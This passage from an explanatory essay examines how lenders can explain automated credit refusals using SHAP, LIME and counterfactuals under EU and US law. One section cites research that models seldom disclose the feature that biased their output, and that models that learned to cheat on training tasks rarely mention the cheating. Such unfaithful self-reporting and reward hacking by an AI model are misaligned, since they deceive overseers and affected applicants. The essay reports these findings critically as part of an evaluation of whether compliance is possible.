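The ruling doesn't mention LIME or SHAP. A SHAP chart could help to show how the lender used an applicant's data, but it is a poor guide to which data the lender used. In the two-bureau example, conditional SHAP gave half the attribution to a report the model never used, and in the credit-line example, the feature that determined the offer scored zero. A plain list of the model's inputs is a better guide. LIME's scores describe a surrogate, so the lender would also have to show that they describe the procedure it actually applied.

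The Court also suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Neither LIME nor SHAP scores contain this information, but the lender can get it by running the model again with different data. A lender that objects to explaining its model because it considers the model a trade secret must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the applicant sees.

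The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, but it can apply even when a lender's staff make the final decision. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) cites an earlier ruling in which the same court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender gives it a determining role. The revised Consumer Credit Directive goes further. According to SmarterArticles, from 20 November 2026 the directive entitles consumers to a clear explanation and a review by a person whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing.

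Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right, to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements (*EU AI Act*). It applies to high-risk systems, which include those used for credit assessment. The duty falls on the organisation that uses the system, so a lender that bought its scoring model would have to provide the explanation (*EU AI Act Article 86*). SHAP scores could help to identify the main elements of a decision, but they contain no information about the system's role, such as whether an officer reviewed the score or who set the pass mark at 50.

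The date from which applicants can use this right is less clear. The AI Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, and the amended timetable reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* doesn't list Article 86 as an exception. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules that classify credit systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. Under the Omnibus, the Act will cover a high-risk system already in use on that date only if its design later changes significantly, though public authorities have a separate deadline. On that wording, an applicant refused today probably can't rely on Article 86, and a lender that keeps its present model could remain exempt for years.

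### What an American refusal notice must contain

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give refused applicants the specific main reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires lenders to accurately describe factors they actually considered and to include every main reason. Listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

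SHAP fits these rules better than it fits the European ones, because it ranks factors and these rules only require the lender to name them. The commentary describes two ways of choosing reasons that amount to SHAP for a simple scorecard. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who barely passed. Suppose a scorecard adds up points for three factors and the pass mark is 50.

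| | Income | Debt | Years employed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This applicant | 12 | 14 | 18 | 44 |
| Average of all applicants | 22 | 20 | 20 | 62 |
| Average of those who just passed | 15 | 21 | 15 | 51 |
| Gap from all applicants | −10 | −6 | −2 | −18 |
| Gap from those who just passed | −3 | −7 | +3 | −7 |

Because the points are added together, the last two rows are exactly the interventional SHAP scores, first with all applicants as the background data and then with only those who barely passed. The commentary allows both methods, but the main reason is income under the first and debt under the second. The second is closer to what the applicant wants to know because it compares her with people who got a loan.

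A model whose features interact has no separate points for each factor, so neither method applies directly. The commentary also accepts any method with "substantially similar" results, but for such a model there may be nothing to compare the results with. The lender must be sure that the reasons are accurate, which is difficult if they change when the explanation is rerun. This often happens with LIME, and it happened with SHAP on one set of loan records.

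In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB told lenders that they may not use an algorithm so complex that they can't give specific and accurate reasons for a refusal. It warned in an endnote that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model and that lenders must be able to validate them, which may be impossible for some models. LIME explanations are approximations of this kind. TreeSHAP computes exact scores, but a lender would still need to check that the stated reason really affected the decision.

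A notice in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The notice describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final", but says the bureau won't enforce or rely on the guidance while reviewing it. The underlying duty remains, because the circular only interpreted the law. NCLC (2025), a guide for consumer lawyers, explains how they can still use the withdrawn documents in court.

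In November 2026 the watchdog group Better Markets criticised guidance from another federal bank regulator, the OCC, for ignoring the fair-lending risks of algorithms that deny credit without clear reasons (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). From 1 January 2027, a Colorado law will require banks to show customers all the data an AI system used to refuse them a loan and to let them correct mistakes (Crosman, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, 2026). An applicant can use this data without understanding the model. If the lender still lists a debt she has paid off, for example, she will recognise the error.

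### Can lenders that use language models comply?

Guo, Wu and Yiu argue in *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, that current methods for explaining large language models can't satisfy financial regulators. They examined six regulatory frameworks and call the present situation "regulatory compliance theater". They want either fundamental advances in understanding these models or limits on where firms can use them.

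Their first argument is that the computation needed for exact SHAP scores doubles with every token. This is true when SHAP goes through every coalition, but a lender can score whole documents instead of tokens. If it treats a 100,000-token file as ten documents, there are only 1,024 coalitions. Running the model on all of them would cost about $128 at the GPT-4o price used earlier, since the average coalition leaves out half the file. Some language models also read a short table instead of a file. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025), for example, uses SHAP to compare language models with LightGBM, a decision-tree method, on structured loan data.

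The argument about computation is stronger when the explanation has to be specific. "Your credit report" is a vague reason for a refusal, but scoring each entry in the report would again involve too many coalitions to compute. The lender would then have to estimate the scores, and no fast method can guarantee the right order for the top reasons.

Guo and colleagues also point out that LIME's rankings vary between runs. This is a weaker reason to think that compliance is impossible, because more samples would reduce the variation, though they would require more computation.

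Their evidence about the reasons models give for their own outputs is more worrying. In one set of experiments, only 1 of 426 biased outputs acknowledged the feature that had biased it. In another, models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks mentioned the cheating less than 2% of the time. These figures cover only cases where researchers knew the model had a hidden reason, so they don't show how many refusal letters would be wrong. But an honest explanation matters most in those cases, and a lender that copied the model's stated reasons would miss nearly all of the hidden ones.

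Some of the paper's numbers make the problem look larger than the evidence supports. The paper cites the 72% of UK financial firms that use AI, but these firms may be using it to detect fraud or summarise documents rather than using a language model to refuse loans. It also cites over $5 trillion of outstanding US consumer credit, which is money people have already borrowed, while most of the notices at issue go to people who were turned down.

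The biggest weakness in the argument is the assumption that attribution and written reasoning are the main ways to comply. The Court of Justice suggested that a lender could also tell the applicant what change would have led to a different result. The lender can test a different debt figure by changing it everywhere it appears in the file and running the language model several times, since its answers can vary. The lender could also use the language model only to extract facts from the file, then apply a scorecard to them.

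Guo and colleagues are therefore right about a lender that gives a language model the applicant's whole file, accepts its decision and sends out the reasons it gives, but they haven't shown that every use of a language model in lending breaks the rules. Their second proposal, restricting where firms use these models, is sensible for credit decisions, where simpler models often work about as well.

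### Clearer features and fewer of them

Much of the difficulty of reading an attribution comes from the features. Alexandra Zytek and colleagues, who have designed explanations for child-welfare staff, argue that even a simple model is hard to understand if its features mean nothing to the reader. A lender's software might store employment as three yes/no columns. A salaried applicant could then see "not self-employed: +2", "not unemployed: +3" and "salaried: +1", when she only needs "employment: +6".

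Adding up SHAP scores in this way is easy because they are designed to add up. The alternative is to treat the group as a single feature from the start, which can give a different answer. In the original loan example, income scored +10, debt −17 and years employed +1. The table shows the result of combining income and debt under the name "finances".

| Method | Finances | Years employed | Total |
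|---|---|---|---|
| Add the separate scores | −7 | +1 | −6 |
| Treat income and debt as one feature | −6 | 0 | −6 |

In the second row, years employed drops to zero because its +1 came from the one order in which it joined after income but before debt, and that order no longer exists. The second method also needs fewer model calls because it has four coalitions instead of eight. But both methods hide that her income helped and her debt hurt, which is the most useful fact in the original scores. A group is informative only if its features usually push the prediction in the same direction or the reader can expand it to see their individual scores.

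Renaming features has limits too. "Your debts compared with your income over three years" is much easier to read than "DTI_36M". "Your financial profile" is also easy to read, but it tells the applicant almost nothing. The CFPB circular noted that American lenders may not tick the closest reason on a sample form if it isn't the factor they used. The same commentary requires them to name a factor even when its connection with repayment is unclear, and gives "age of automobile" as an example. Replacing that with "your assets" would make the notice easier to accept but less accurate.

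Another approach is to show fewer features. LIME does this by design, and the American commentary's advice to give no more than four reasons has a similar effect. But a short list can leave out most of the explanation. Suppose a model with 44 features scores an applicant 32 points below average. Four features lower her score by 3 points each, and the other 40 lower it by half a point each. The four main reasons account for only 12 of the 32 points, so even if she dealt with all of them, she might still be far from a loan. A line reading "40 smaller factors: −20" would take little space and keep her from thinking that the four reasons were the whole explanation.

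The choice of comparison matters as much as the number of features. In the scorecard example, the applicant was 18 points below the average applicant but only 7 below those who had just passed. A statement based on the second comparison is contrastive, meaning it explains why one thing happened instead of another: "Compared with people who narrowly got a loan, you lost 7 points for debt and 3 for income, and gained 3 for years employed." This addresses Kumar and colleagues' complaint that people seldom have the average in mind. It still doesn't show her what to do, because her points for debt might not change until she had repaid most of the debt.

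### One refusal written three ways

The lender in the original example could put its explanation into words in several ways. The first is a caption for the SHAP chart:

> Your score was 44, and you needed 50. The chart starts at 50, which is also the average for past applicants. Your debts lowered your score by 17 points, your income raised it by 10, and your years of employment raised it by 1. The chart does not show what would happen if any of these changed.

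The second is a narrative based on the same scores:

> We could not offer you a loan because of your debts. High debts leave less money for repayments. Your good income and steady employment helped your application, but they were not enough to make up for what you owe.

The third is a counterfactual, which needs new information. Suppose she owes $30,000, and the lender runs the model with smaller debts and finds that her score reaches 50 at $24,000:

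> Our records show that you owe $30,000. If you had owed $24,000 and everything else had been the same, we would have approved your loan.

| Version | What it leaves out | What it adds to the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Caption | Any change that would have helped | The pass mark and a warning about misreading the chart |
| Narrative | All the numbers, including the pass mark | A reason why debt matters, and the words "good" and "steady" |
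| Counterfactual | Income, years employed and other changes that would have worked | The debt figure the lender used and a tested change |

The narrative is the most approachable of the three and the least reliable. Its claim that the model penalises debt because debt leaves less money for repayments has no support in the SHAP scores. "Steady employment helped" is a generous reading of +1, because replacing her years of employment with other applicants' values would leave her score at 44 on average. The last sentence also suggests that a higher income would have made up for the debt, which the lender hasn't tested.

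Only the counterfactual answers her question about what would have changed the result. It also lets her spot a mistake in the debt figure. It can take little compute. If the score crosses 50 only once as debt falls, the lender can repeatedly halve the range between $0 and $30,000 and locate the crossing to within about $30 in eleven model calls. The SHAP scores for the same three features took 701 calls with 100 background rows.

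But she may read a counterfactual as a promise about her next application, when it only describes the one she made. By the time she has repaid $6,000, the lender may have retrained its model. If she repays the debt out of her savings and the model also counts savings, the counterfactual may no longer hold, because it assumed that only her debt would change. The lender should also check that the change is possible, because she couldn't act on "if you were ten years younger" even if it were correct.

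There are usually many possible counterfactuals. A higher income might have worked too, or a smaller increase in income with a smaller cut in debt. A lender could pick the change that is easiest for the applicant, or the one that is least embarrassing to itself. Showing two or three changes would help, but it would make the letter longer.

The user studies of counterfactuals described earlier tested how well people understood a model or made decisions with it. They didn't test whether refused applicants later applied successfully, which would be the best measure of whether the advice was useful.

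### Adding an expert's commentary

Hur and colleagues (2025) compared doctors who saw a model's advice alone, with a SHAP chart, or with the chart and an expert's written clinical explanation. The doctors followed the advice most and reported the most trust and satisfaction when they had the clinical explanation.

This shows that doctors find the chart more persuasive when someone explains it in their own terms, but not that they made better decisions. The commentary also comes from medical knowledge, not from the model, so if a model relied on a patient's age for a bad reason, such as a quirk in the hospital's records, a clinician could still write a convincing paragraph about why age matters.

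A lender's commentary has the same weakness. "High debts leave less money for repayments" is true of borrowers in general, so it would sound just as convincing if the model had misread her file. The lender can reduce this danger by keeping claims about the model separate from general claims about lending, for example by writing "The model lowered your score because of your debts" and then "Lenders generally worry about debt because it leaves less money for repayments."

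### Narratives written by language models

Writing a commentary for every applicant would take too long, so researchers have turned to language models. A lender can give a language model the SHAP scores, the feature names and some instructions, and ask it to write a paragraph. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) reports that financial institutions are already experimenting with these explanations, and warns that they may be plausible without being faithful to the underlying model.

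Explingo, a system by Zytek and colleagues, uses language models to write the narratives and to grade them for accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness. The researchers found that a few examples written by people helped the system produce good narratives, but that grading was still difficult in complicated subject areas.

Martens and colleagues reported that more than 90% of the members of the public they surveyed found narratives based on SHAP scores convincing. But a narrative can be convincing even when parts of it have no basis in the scores, as with the one about "steady employment" above.

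A narrative can be wrong because the SHAP scores misrepresent the model or because the text misrepresents the scores. Some errors in the text are simple, such as saying that debt raised the score when it lowered it, or putting the features in the wrong order. Others are harder to notice. Suppose a hospital's model relies on the patient's ID number, as in the data set that Ribeiro and colleagues described, and SHAP correctly gives that number the highest score. A language model might replace "patient ID" with the more plausible "your medical records", hiding a fault that readers could have seen in the scores.

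Even a low error rate adds up when a lender sends many letters. If each statement about a feature has a 2% chance of being wrong and each letter contains four of them, about 780 in every 10,000 letters will contain at least one mistake, assuming the errors are independent. An applicant can't tell whether her letter is one of them, because she doesn't have the scores.

The lender has the SHAP scores, so the gap between the narrative and the scores is easier to close than the gap between the scores and the model. A program can extract each claim from the narrative, check its sign, size and rank against the scores, and reject any text that mentions a feature they don't cover. If a second language model does the checking, it can make mistakes too. A checker that has only the scores can't tell whether an added reason, such as the one about repayments, is true of the scoring model.

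A lender can avoid most of these errors by using a template of fixed sentences that a program fills in, such as "Your debts of $30,000 lowered your score by 17 points." The wording will be repetitive, but each applicant normally reads only one letter. A person can also check the fixed sentences once for all applicants, including the sentence that warns against misreading the score.

Language models have a clearer advantage over templates when the applicant asks a follow-up question, such as what would have happened if she had earned $5,000 more, because no template can anticipate every question. A language model that has only her SHAP scores would have to guess, and would probably answer that the extra income would help because income scored +10. If the lender lets it run the scoring model, it can put the higher income into her application and report the new score.
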